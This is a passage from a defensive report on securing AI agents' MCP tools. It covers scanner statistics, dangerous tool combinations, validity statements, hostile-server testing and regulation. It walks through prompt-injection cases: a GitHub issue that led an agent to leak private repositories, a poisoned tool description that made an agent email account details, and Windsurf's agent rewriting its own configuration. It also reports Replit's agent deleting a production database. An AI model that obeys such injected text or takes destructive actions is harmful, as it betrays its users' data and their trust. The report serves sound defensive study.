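The program avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write or run things. This protects the test system but leaves some of the most dangerous tools untested. The program can also miss a server that encrypts data or sends it directly to an attacker. Kan and colleagues add that harmful code may run only with a particular input or in a particular environment. A clean test run therefore can't show that a tool is safe, though testing can give a reviewer useful evidence when it finds a problem.

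### Why most alerts can be false

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful tools are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a catalogue has 10,000 tools and 1% of them are harmful. A scanner detects 95% of the harmful tools and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Of the 100 harmful tools, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 harmless tools, it flags 495.

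Only 95 of the 590 alerts are correct, or about 16%. In general, if p is the share of harmful tools, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same hypothetical catalogue gives very different results with the rates from the experiments:

| Scanner | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95 | 495 | 16% |
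| Cisco MCP Scanner | 37 | 60 | 38% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli's text matching | 44 | 713 | 6% |
| All six scanners together | 92 | 6,499 | 1.4% |

These calculations assume that the catalogue contains the same kinds of attack as each experiment, which a real catalogue wouldn't. The results also depend on the share of harmful tools, which is very uncertain from the field counts. If that share were 0.1%, only about 2% of the alerts in the illustration would be correct.

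The scanner in the illustration is still useful. Only five of the 9,410 tools it doesn't flag are harmful, so a company that chose among them would face a risk of about one in 1,900 per tool, compared with one in 100 before the scan. The company could avoid flagged tools when there are good alternatives.

The burden also depends on how many tools the scanner has to cover. At two hours per alert, a marketplace with all 10,000 tools would need 1,180 hours to investigate the 590 alerts. A company that wants only 50 tools would expect about three alerts and could investigate them in a day. False alarms are therefore a weaker objection to scanning a short approved list than to scanning an open catalogue.

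### What people can recognise

Most alerts that a person investigates are false, and someone who approves an agent's calls will see even fewer real attacks. Suppose an employee confirms 50 calls a day for 250 working days, and one of those calls is malicious. Approving every call without reading it would be right 12,499 times out of 12,500, so the employee could easily get into the habit of doing so.

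Huang and colleagues assume that users develop such approval fatigue but didn't measure how often users read or reject requests. They examined what the approval screens showed. Only Cline received a high rating for making a tool's inputs visible. Cursor and Langflow were rated low, and the other four clients were in between. Even in Cline, users had to scroll sideways to see a long value in full, the weakness that the WhatsApp attack exploited.

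Warnings varied too. Cline warned the user of a security problem and explained the danger. Cursor showed no warning about the private files that the poisoned tool requested, although the user had only asked it to add two numbers. A clear warning gives the user a better chance of deciding correctly, but the comparison doesn't show how many people would act on one.

Huang and colleagues also mention a 20-person study by Song and colleagues. A study that small can reveal a confusing screen, but it gives only a rough estimate of how people behave. If 10 of 20 people approved a harmful request, the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. A larger test would also have to mix a few attacks into a lot of ordinary work, because participants who expect an attack will probably read more carefully than they do in their normal work.

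Users may also miss a harmful tool when the agent still completes their task. Lee and colleagues' agents usually finished the user's task even when they called a tool that posed as a required step. The researchers didn't test whether users would notice, but someone who receives a completed sales report has little reason to look for a theft.

Reviewers who read the code have more information than users, but well-hidden harmful code can look ordinary to them too. Hu and colleagues inspected 130 of the tools they had altered and saw no obvious irregularities in structure, even though they knew each one contained something harmful. They were checking whether the code looked realistic, so their result doesn't show how often reviewers would detect an attack.

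An approval screen can't reveal some changes to a tool. Kan and colleagues note that a user's confirmation authorizes a tool call but doesn't verify the code behind it. If the firm behind a hosted calendar changed only its code, an employee could read every word on the screen before clicking "approve" and see no sign of the change.

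## Can tools be judged one at a time?

A company that approves tools one at a time usually lets its staff combine any approved tools. This is reasonable if dangerous combinations are rare, or if the application can block them with a simple rule.

Approved tools can be dangerous together in two ways. Their combined capabilities can create a way to steal data, as happened when the helpdesk assistant gained a calendar. Text from one tool can also change how the agent uses another, as in the WhatsApp attack. A company can block this kind of theft by removing any one of the capabilities it requires, but that does little against harmful text, which can come from a tool with none of those capabilities.

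### A trusted server with every capability

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated how GitHub's official server can supply the whole route by itself:

1. A user has a public code repository and several private ones, and has connected Claude Desktop to the GitHub server.
2. An attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, where anyone may do so.
3. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
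4. The agent follows instructions in the attacker's issue, reads the private repositories, and puts what it finds into a pull request in the public one. The attacker can read it there.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the issue, a complaint that the project's author deserved more recognition, with a request for a description of all the author's other work. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs says many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

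No tool in this attack was malicious, and Invariant Labs says GitHub can't fix the problem by changing the server's code. A reviewer who judged the tools one at a time would have seen one that reads issues, one that reads code and one that opens pull requests, all of which a developer needs. A reviewer who looked at the whole server could have spotted how an attacker could combine them, but rejecting the server would have kept developers from using it for a lot of useful work.

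Invariant Labs recommends a rule that lets the agent work with only one repository per session, and offers a product to enforce it. Once the agent has opened the public repository, the rule blocks calls to the private ones. A developer who wants to change a library and then the program that uses it would need two sessions. The rule compares the repository named in each call, so a tool that searches all of a user's repositories at once would need to be handled separately.

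GitHub's server also has a read-only mode, which stops the agent from opening pull requests. About 17% of users had turned it on, according to the Model Context Protocol project's March post. Read-only mode closes this route, but the agent might still be able to send the data out through another connected server.

### How common are the ingredients?

*Parasites in the Toolchain* measured how many servers could provide part of such a route. The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public catalogues, including only servers they could install and start with a single command. They looked for three capabilities that closely match Willison's lethal trifecta.

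A language model first classified each tool from its description and input schema, and three people checked the results. The researchers then had an agent use the tools it had singled out, to confirm that they could really do what their descriptions suggested:

| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches text that an attacker could have written | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
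| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of the three | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Only two of the 370 servers had everything an attacker would need to steal data. Reviewing each server separately would therefore flag those two and pass the other 368, which are dangerous only when combined with other servers.

These are probably undercounts. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 tools (46%) seemed to have a relevant capability, but the researchers confirmed only 8.7%. Some of the others may have been harmless, but about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get, for instance because they needed a credit card, and other servers failed to run.

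The counts allow a rough estimate of how quickly the danger grows with the size of a toolset. Suppose someone picks k servers at random from this collection. The chance that none of them can send data out is about

(1 − 96/1,360)ᵏ

The same calculation works for the other two capabilities. Allowing for the cases in which two or three capabilities are missing at once gives the chance that the toolset has all three:

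| Servers in the toolset | Chance of all three capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

Real users don't choose servers at random. Someone who connects email, a web browser and a folder of documents gets all three capabilities from three servers. Many agents also have built-in tools for reading files or running commands, which this estimate leaves out. The true chances of having all three are therefore probably higher, especially for small toolsets. Approving servers one at a time may work for an agent with two or three narrow ones, but it's hard to defend for an agent with twenty.

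### Why other counts are much higher

Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data "in the same toolset", according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. The equivalent figure in *Parasites in the Toolchain* is far lower, at 2 out of 96, or about 2%.

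It's hard to tell how much of this gap is real. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026), Noma analysed "hundreds" of popular servers and skills and sorted their capabilities into eight risky categories. Neither article gives the exact number or explains how Noma confirmed that a server had a capability. "Toolset" could also mean either one server's tools or everything connected to the same agent, and a figure of one half is much less surprising if it means the second.

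The samples also differ. Noma looked at servers that organisations had deployed, which often connect to email, customer records and other services that require an account. The academic researchers had to leave out many such servers, so their 2% may be too low for a typical company.

In a third count, munio's developers ran their open-source scanner on 763 public servers in March 2026 and reported dangerous combinations of tools in about 350 of them (46%). A typical combination was a tool that reads files and one that sends web requests. But the scanner mainly checked input schemas and didn't confirm that the combinations could be exploited. Such a pair also lacks the third ingredient, a tool that brings in an attacker's text, although another server could supply it. The share of servers that are dangerous by themselves therefore ranges from 0.15% to 46%, depending on which combinations count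 as dangerous and how much proof one requires.

### From a possible route to a working attack

*Parasites in the Toolchain* tested how often such routes work by building ten chains from popular tools and attacking each one ten times. Nine chains used tools from different servers, and one used a single Microsoft 365 server. The agent ran in Cursor with automatic approval.

Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The one that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a service for cataloguing record collections. The researchers concluded that attackers have more trouble getting a model to chain tools that have little to do with each other. This raises the risk for companies, because people tend to connect tools that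 are useful together.

Results varied widely by model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 75 attempts on the web, file and email chain, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53. Those models date from 2025, but newer ones also vary. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested pairs of skills in which one finds a target and the other acts on it. For example, one skill might list files and the other delete them. Attacks succeeded in an average of 1.4% of cases with only the second skill installed, and never with only the first. With both, the rate exceeded 90% on DeepSeek-V4. It was also high on GPT-5.5 but lower on the older GPT-5.4, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will make combinations safer.

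*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) estimated the number of dangerous pairs of skills in a whole registry. Its scanner flagged pairs that matched a risky pattern, and people checked a sample with help from language models. They judged 18.2% of the sampled warnings to be real, which implies about 14,000 real risks among about 77,000 warnings. Checking skills one by one would have missed all 14,000. But a reviewer who investigated the warnings would find more than four false ones for each real one.

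The study also tested a model on the same harmful request with different skills installed. The model complied most often when it had no skills. The combination of skills determines what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it still depends on the model. The 14,000 pairs are therefore opportunities for an attacker, and many may never lead to harm.

### When one tool's description affects another

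*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a hostile tool influences the agent only through the tool's description. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to verify their identity and then transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The agent also has access to a backup tool, whose description contains an instruction to email the account details to a certain address before any transfer. The agent sends the email and makes the transfer without calling the backup tool.

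A reviewer could catch this blatant example by reading one description, but Shi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that tools can be judged one at a time. A description can steer an agent without mentioning another tool, and many descriptions mention other tools for good reasons, for example to tell the agent to verify a customer before transferring money. Whether such an instruction is harmful depends on the task and on the other tools.

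Their defense, Tool-Guard, separates the descriptions while the agent works:

1. It keeps two lists of tools. At the start, all tools are on a list called "Others", and the list called "Influenced" is empty.
2. At each step, it asks the model for the next action twice, once for each list. The model sees only the descriptions on that list and may answer that no tool is suitable.
3. Before a call runs, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request, and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier results. These checks don't include the tool descriptions.
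4. If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to the "Influenced" list and asks again.

In the bank example, the email to a strange address would fail the checks, and Tool-Guard would move the email tool to the second list. The model could still send a legitimate email, but it would no longer see the backup tool's instruction when deciding whether to send one. Tool-Guard can move whole MCP servers between the lists in the same way.

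Shi and colleagues tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark, where they poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely used:

| Test on GPT-4o-mini | Attack success without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned descriptions | 10.3% | 0% |
| Descriptions that a program had optimized against the defense (PAIR method) | 15.5% | 2.1% |

Over five repeats of the original test, the average with Tool-Guard was 0.8% on GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% on GPT-4o. All the models tested are now old.

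Without an attack, Tool-Guard increased token use about 1.5 times, from 0.84 million to 1.22 million. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long, which may bother users more. A poisoned tool could still disrupt an agent's work. With the defense running, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62% of tasks without an attack but only 38% during one.

The checks stop most attacks even when the toolset isn't divided. When Shi and colleagues removed the division and kept only the checks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded just as rarely, at 2.1%. But the agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 59% for the full system. The division lets the agent find a way to continue after a check blocks a harmful call. It also has a gap, because a poisoned tool that fails a check joins the tools it might influence.

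### Which remedy fits which combination

A company can choose among three remedies, and none of them covers both problems completely:

| Remedy | Against capabilities that form a route | Against text that influences another tool | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions or agents | Works if no session has the whole route and no untrusted text or private data passes between sessions | Works only between tools in different sessions | People have to carry information across |
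| Rules on sets of capabilities | Works if the labels are correct | Works only if the rule treats descriptions as untrusted text | Someone has to label every tool, and some useful combinations are lost |
| Keeping descriptions apart | Doesn't remove the route | Works between tools on different lists | More tokens and longer waits |

Keeping tools separate requires limiting which ones an agent can use together. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that putting servers on different networks gives limited protection when one agent can communicate with several of them, because the agent connects the networks. Using two agents doesn't help if one passes an attacker's text to the other, as happened in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test with job applicants. A helpdesk company could use its calendar in a separate session, but an employee would then have to enter each callback by hand.

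Rules on capabilities can be very simple. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to give every tool a color. Red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue tools can take an action that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The agent may never have both colors at once. This is the best case for judging tools one at a time, because a reviewer can label each tool separately and leave the application to handle combinations. But the rule would forbid an agent from reading a stranger's bug report and then opening a pull request to fix the bug, which is why many developers connect the GitHub server.

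Keeping tool descriptions apart wouldn't by itself have stopped the GitHub theft, because the attacker's text was in an issue and every description was honest. Tool-Guard's checks might have blocked the pull request, since the user had only asked the agent to look at the issues. Shi and colleagues didn't test that kind of attack.

Some damage requires only one tool. Security Boulevard reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records in July 2025, with no attacker involved. A reviewer who looked only at that agent's database access could have seen the danger. Tools that can delete things or run arbitrary code are therefore still worth reviewing individually, however a company handles combinations of tools.

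### What would settle the question

Most of these studies count servers or skills in catalogues, but a company needs to know what its agents have connected at the same time. Researchers could collect a large sample of real toolsets, label every tool, and report how many toolsets contain a complete route. They could then apply a rule such as Kellogg's and measure how many ordinary tasks it would block.

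*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) published 9,200 entries from configuration files in public code repositories, each recording that a project has set up a particular server. The dataset also describes many servers' tools, so researchers could group the entries by project and look for complete routes.

The result would probably be an undercount, because Tounoussi and colleagues couldn't match 3,225 of the entries (35%) to a known server, and any of these might supply the missing part of a route. They also haven't measured how many of the matches are correct. The files show what developers configured, which may differ from what they used, and don't cover servers that office workers connect through personal accounts.

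A company could get a better answer from its own records. Suppose it has 1,000 employees with agents. If 1% of their toolsets contain a complete route, a reviewer could examine those ten toolsets by hand and let everyone else choose freely from the approved list. If half do, the company would need an automatic rule, and it could check its log of tool calls to see how many employees actually use the combinations the rule would forbid.

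## What an assessment should say about tools added later

People who rely on an assessment after the toolset has changed need to know whether it still applies. The assessor is best placed to tell them, because nobody else knows which facts the conclusion depended on. The assessor can attach a validity statement of a page or two that lists those facts and explains how to check them.

### The parts of a validity statement

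A useful statement has six parts:

1. A record of what the assessor examined. This includes each server and its version, a hash of each tool definition, the tools' permissions, the data sources and who can write to them, and the version of the agent application.
2. The conclusions, with the conditions each one rests on and a check for each condition.
3. The kinds of tool that people can add without invalidating the conclusions.
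4. The changes that require a reassessment.
5. An expiry date.
6. The people to tell about a change.

The conditions need to cover only facts whose change could make a conclusion false. Pessimistic assumptions make a conclusion stay valid longer because fewer changes can affect it. The helpdesk assessor assumed that the model would follow an attacker's instructions, so the company can switch to another model without affecting the result. An assessor who had relied on the model refusing those instructions would have to name the model's version and repeat the tests whenever it changed.

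A check has to be something a person or program can run and that can fail. "The server can't connect to an outside address" qualifies because it can be tested this way, unlike "The calendar's operator is trustworthy." If no check exists, as with the code on another company's server, the assessor should assume the worst or record the assumption as unverified.

This format works for all three views. With a fixed toolset, the record is detailed and the third part is empty. If the company relies on limits that hold for any tool, the third part is broad and most conditions concern the program that enforces the limits. A company that reassesses at every change depends mainly on the fourth and sixth parts.

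### A statement for the helpdesk assistant

A short statement for the original helpdesk assistant might look like this, with invented dates and version numbers:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion A | An outsider can't use the assistant to obtain another customer's record. |
| Conclusion B | An outsider can't use the assistant to change or delete a customer's record. |
| Accepted risk | An outsider can cause a misleading internal note. |
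| Examined on 1 March | Application version 4.2 and the company's own server, version 1.8, with `read_tickets`, `search_customers` and `write_note`. The server can read tickets and customer records and add notes. Customers write the tickets. An appendix lists the hashes of the definitions and code. |
| Additions already covered | Tools that only return text, on servers that the company runs and has cut off from outside networks |
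| Reassess before use | Any other new tool, any change to a recorded tool's definition, code or permissions, and any change to who can read notes or how the application displays text |
| Expiry | 1 September, or earlier for any conclusion whose conditions fail |
| People to tell | The security team before a new tool becomes available, and the helpdesk manager if a condition fails |

The two conclusions rest on these conditions:

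| Condition | Check | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No tool can send data outside the company. | At each start, the application looks for tools that are neither in the record nor already covered. | A |
| 2. Only staff can read notes. | A tester logs in as a customer and looks for a marked note. | A |
| 3. Notes and answers appear as plain text. | A tester puts an image link in each and confirms that the application doesn't load it. | A |
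| 4. No tool can change customer records. | A tester tries to edit a fake record with the permissions of each tool. | B |
| 5. The assistant has no command line or web browser. | A program compares the application's settings with the record. | A and B |

The calendar server breaks condition 1, because `create_event` emails its text to outside guests. Conclusion A lapses as soon as the assistant can use the tool, even if the expiry date is months away. Conclusion B still holds, since the calendar can't change customer records. Linking each condition to a conclusion saves the reviewer from redoing the whole assessment.

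The `book_callback` tool isn't already covered, because it writes to a calendar, so it also needs a reassessment, which it would pass. The chat inbox is covered if it runs on one of the company's isolated servers, but not if an outside firm runs it. Every call sends its arguments to the server's operator. A ticket could therefore contain an instruction to search the chats using another customer's address as the search term, and the firm, or anyone who had broken into it, would receive that address.

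Listing the covered additions prevents the statement from lapsing too often. At the rate Bharti measured for registry entries, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen servers changes its entry within 30 days is

1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 72%

If every such change ended the assessment, it would rarely last two months.

The expiry date covers changes that no check detects, such as new code on a remote server or a new attack technique. If such a change has a chance q of making a conclusion false each month, and the months are independent, the chance that the conclusion is still true after t months is (1 − q)ᵗ. This chance falls to 90% after about five months if q is 2%, and after one month if q is 10%. Nobody has measured q, so the date is a judgement, and it should be earlier if the system relies on servers that other companies run.

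### Testing with a hostile server

Testers can't examine tools that don't exist yet, but they can write a hostile server and see what the system does with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, supports this kind of test. It recommends evaluating agents under changing conditions, including changes in their tools, and testing them in a sandbox before deployment.

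The testers and the company first agree on the scope in writing. They choose a test copy of the system, fake records, an outside address that the testers control, and a person who can stop the test. For the helpdesk, the test could then go like this:

1. The testers add a fake customer with a phone number that appears nowhere else.
2. Using an ordinary employee's account, they try to connect their server. It offers one tool, `get_holidays`, which returns a list of public holidays.
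3. If the connection works, they rewrite the tool's description so that it asks for the fake customer's phone number with every call.
4. They restore the description and put the same request in the tool's results instead.
5. They add a second tool that uses the name `search_customers`.
6. After each step, they record whether the application blocked the change, whether the phone number reached them, and how long it took for anyone to receive an alert.
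7. They disconnect the server and confirm that its tools and any saved approvals are gone.

If an employee isn't supposed to be able to connect a server, the second step tests that rule. The testers can then have an administrator connect the server so they can test the remaining controls.

Testers can use the three yes/no flags from the data-theft test to choose other tools to simulate. The flags give eight possible kinds of tool. The original helpdesk toolset has every part of the lethal trifecta except a way to send data out, so any of the four kinds that can send data out would complete it. The testers can build a simple example of each of the eight kinds and check whether the application withholds only those four. An application that withholds all eight passes the security test, but employees will find it much less useful.

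One successful theft proves that a condition is false. A lack of success proves less. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the attack's success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

This applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker could adapt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation. Results that don't depend on the model, such as whether the application refused the connection, are therefore the most durable.

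### The dispute over MCP's local servers

A hostile server can reach an agent through an employee's mistake, a flaw in the application or a feature of the protocol, so it isn't always clear who should have stopped it. OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about this in April 2026.

To start a local MCP server, the agent application runs a command from its configuration, such as one that launches a Python program. The official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explained that if the command doesn't start a server, the library reports an error only after running it. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any command on that machine.

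OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a systemic vulnerability in the protocol's design. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported flaws in products such as LiteLLM and Windsurf. The working attacks are more informative than the numbers in the title, because downloads don't show how many machines an attacker can reach and 200,000 is an upper estimate. OX counted just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

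Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that Anthropic told OX this wasn't a valid vulnerability because the attack requires "explicit user permission for the file change". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic as calling the design "a secure default". It also quotes LangChain, which makes a library for building agents, as saying that application authors must check untrusted input. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this type of connection, but still held developers responsible for securing their code.

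Anthropic has a reasonable case. The feature exists to start programs, and a malicious local server can harm the machine however the application starts it. The Model Context Protocol project takes the same position in its security policy, which states that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, argues that OX's finding is narrower than its headline and that the fault lies with applications that let outsiders choose the command. Smimite points out that the official Python library for building servers isn't among the affected products, but this only partly answers OX, whose example uses the part of the official library that starts servers.

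OX Security's strongest evidence is that some users had no chance to refuse. In the coding program Windsurf, a prompt injection got the agent to edit its own configuration without showing the user what would change, and the new command ran immediately. Langflow, a web-based program for building agents, let a stranger send a configuration without logging in, so the server's owner didn't approve anything. OX found 915 publicly accessible copies of Langflow. But Windsurf was the only coding program OX found where the attack needed no action from the user.

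OX suggested that Anthropic limit users to a list of predefined commands, or make developers set a clearly labelled "unsafe" option before the library would run arbitrary ones. Because many projects use the library, the option would warn many developers, though it wouldn't stop an attack. A list of permitted programs could fail if it didn't also restrict their arguments. Flowise, another program for building agents, had such a list, and OX got around it by passing its own command as an argument to a permitted program.

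Anthropic's answer holds only if a person approves every change to the server configuration. That was not true of Windsurf or Langflow, and an assessor should test whether it is true of any other application. For clients that offer one-click installation of local servers, a Model Context Protocol specification proposal requires a consent dialog that shows the exact command and all its arguments. That wording doesn't clearly cover an agent that edits the configuration file itself.

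The assessor should also test whether the application asks for approval again after a rug pull. *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients didn't ask again when a tool's description changed. Registries offered little extra protection, since nine of the 11 that OX tried accepted its malicious test entry.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the protocol's July revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to application developers and the machines at each end of a connection. If so, the record should name the protocol version as well as the application.

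### What the joint guidance asks of adopters

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* places much of the responsibility on the organisations that build and use agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. Its co-authors are the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The guidance includes the following recommendations for tools that change:

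- **Inventories:** keep a trusted registry of third-party components and a separate registry of agents. Compare the second with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent that isn't listed.
- **Third-party tools:** check that each component comes from a trusted source and is up to date. Allow only approved tools and versions, verify them regularly, and log their use.
- **Changes:** evaluate agents throughout development, including with different tools and models. Once they are in use, check permissions at each request and carry out regular security assessments.
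- **Responsibility:** define in policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and assign responsibility for errors.

The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that handles support tickets. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing it thoroughly and gives it broad access. An attacker breaks into the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only once, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

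This is similar to the helpdesk example, but the helpdesk theft uses only legitimate permissions, so checking each one separately wouldn't stop it. The agencies warn elsewhere that examining each component alone is not enough.

Two parts of the advice are hard to apply to a tool that an employee adds. The agencies don't define "regularly" or specify which changes require a new assessment. They also put the component registry and the list of approved tools in a section meant mainly for developers and vendors, though operators "may want to reference" it when choosing agents. The company running the helpdesk is an operator, but it should adopt those recommendations too, because its employee connects the calendar.

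The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Because `search_customers` returns payment histories, a company that followed this guidance closely might not have built this assistant.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended validating third-party tools and running regular red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to define who is accountable for data passing to and from external systems, and to monitor the outside tools their agents use. A validity statement could record both duties by naming a person responsible for each server.

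### Ongoing authorization under NIST's framework

US federal agencies already have a process for systems that change after approval. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its Risk Management Framework, Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2 (2018). Other organisations can adopt it voluntarily.

A senior official, called the authorizing official, decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. The official sets conditions, an end date or a schedule for reviews, and events that may trigger an earlier review. These closely match the parts of a validity statement. If the agency monitors the system well enough, it can move to ongoing authorization. The official then reviews current information at set intervals and after important events, so the system doesn't need a completely new authorization every few years.

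If an employee at a federal agency wanted to connect the calendar, the agency's change-control rules would require it to analyse the effect on security. The agency might treat the connection as a "significant change", which NIST defines as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. NIST's examples include a new application and a change in how the system processes information. The calendar would very likely qualify because it creates a way to steal data. The authorizing official would then have to decide whether to accept the risk, and couldn't delegate that decision to the employee or the helpdesk manager.

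The framework doesn't settle whether every new tool counts as a significant change. NIST wrote it before MCP existed and lets each organisation refine the definition. An agency could reasonably decide that a text-only tool on an isolated server needs only a brief analysis. It could also wrongly class every new connection as routine because the employee hasn't installed any software. The agency should write its rule for new tools into the authorization before employees can add any.

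### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has stricter rules on change, but they apply only to high-risk AI, which includes systems that filter job applications but normally not a customer helpdesk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

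Suppose a recruitment firm uses a high-risk hiring assistant after the first of these dates, and an employee connects the calendar to arrange interviews. The assistant's provider, the company that put it on the market, must already have completed a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new one. Under Article 3, a change made after release is a substantial modification if

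the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, **and** it affects compliance **or** changes the system's intended purpose

The calendar could let an attacker steal applicants' data, which would probably affect compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. It is harder to tell whether the provider foresaw the change. The provider may have added support for MCP servers and expected customers to connect them, but never considered a tool that emails outside guests. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's plan must be.

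Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. If connecting a calendar counts as a substantial modification, an employee who does it in a minute could create months of work for the recruitment firm. An added tool could also bring an older system under the duties, because systems already on the market when the duties start are generally covered only after a significant change in design.

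Under Article 43 of the Act, a change also isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it at the start and described it in the technical documentation. But that rule refers to systems that continue to learn after release, and an agent that gains access to a calendar hasn't learned anything in the usual sense. A provider could still describe the permitted kinds of tool in its documentation and argue that it had foreseen them under Article 3. The "Additions already covered" entry in the helpdesk statement could serve as a model.

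For the same three events, the NIST and EU rules would probably lead to these results:

| Event | NIST framework, at a federal agency | EU AI Act, for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| A user connects the calendar | The agency analyses the change, and the authorizing official probably has to review it | A new conformity assessment if the provider didn't foresee the change and it affects compliance |
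| A user connects a text-only tool on an isolated company server | The agency analyses the change and may leave the authorization as it is | No new assessment if compliance and purpose stay the same |
| An outside operator changes only the code behind a connected tool | The agency has to respond if its monitoring reveals the change | No clear answer on whether this modifies the system, or who made the modification |

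Contracts can partly fill the gap in the last row. Article 25 requires a high-risk system's provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt. The agreement could require suppliers to give notice before they change their code, but it binds only the provider and its suppliers. If the recruitment firm's employee connects a calendar the provider has never heard of, the firm would have to arrange such notices itself.
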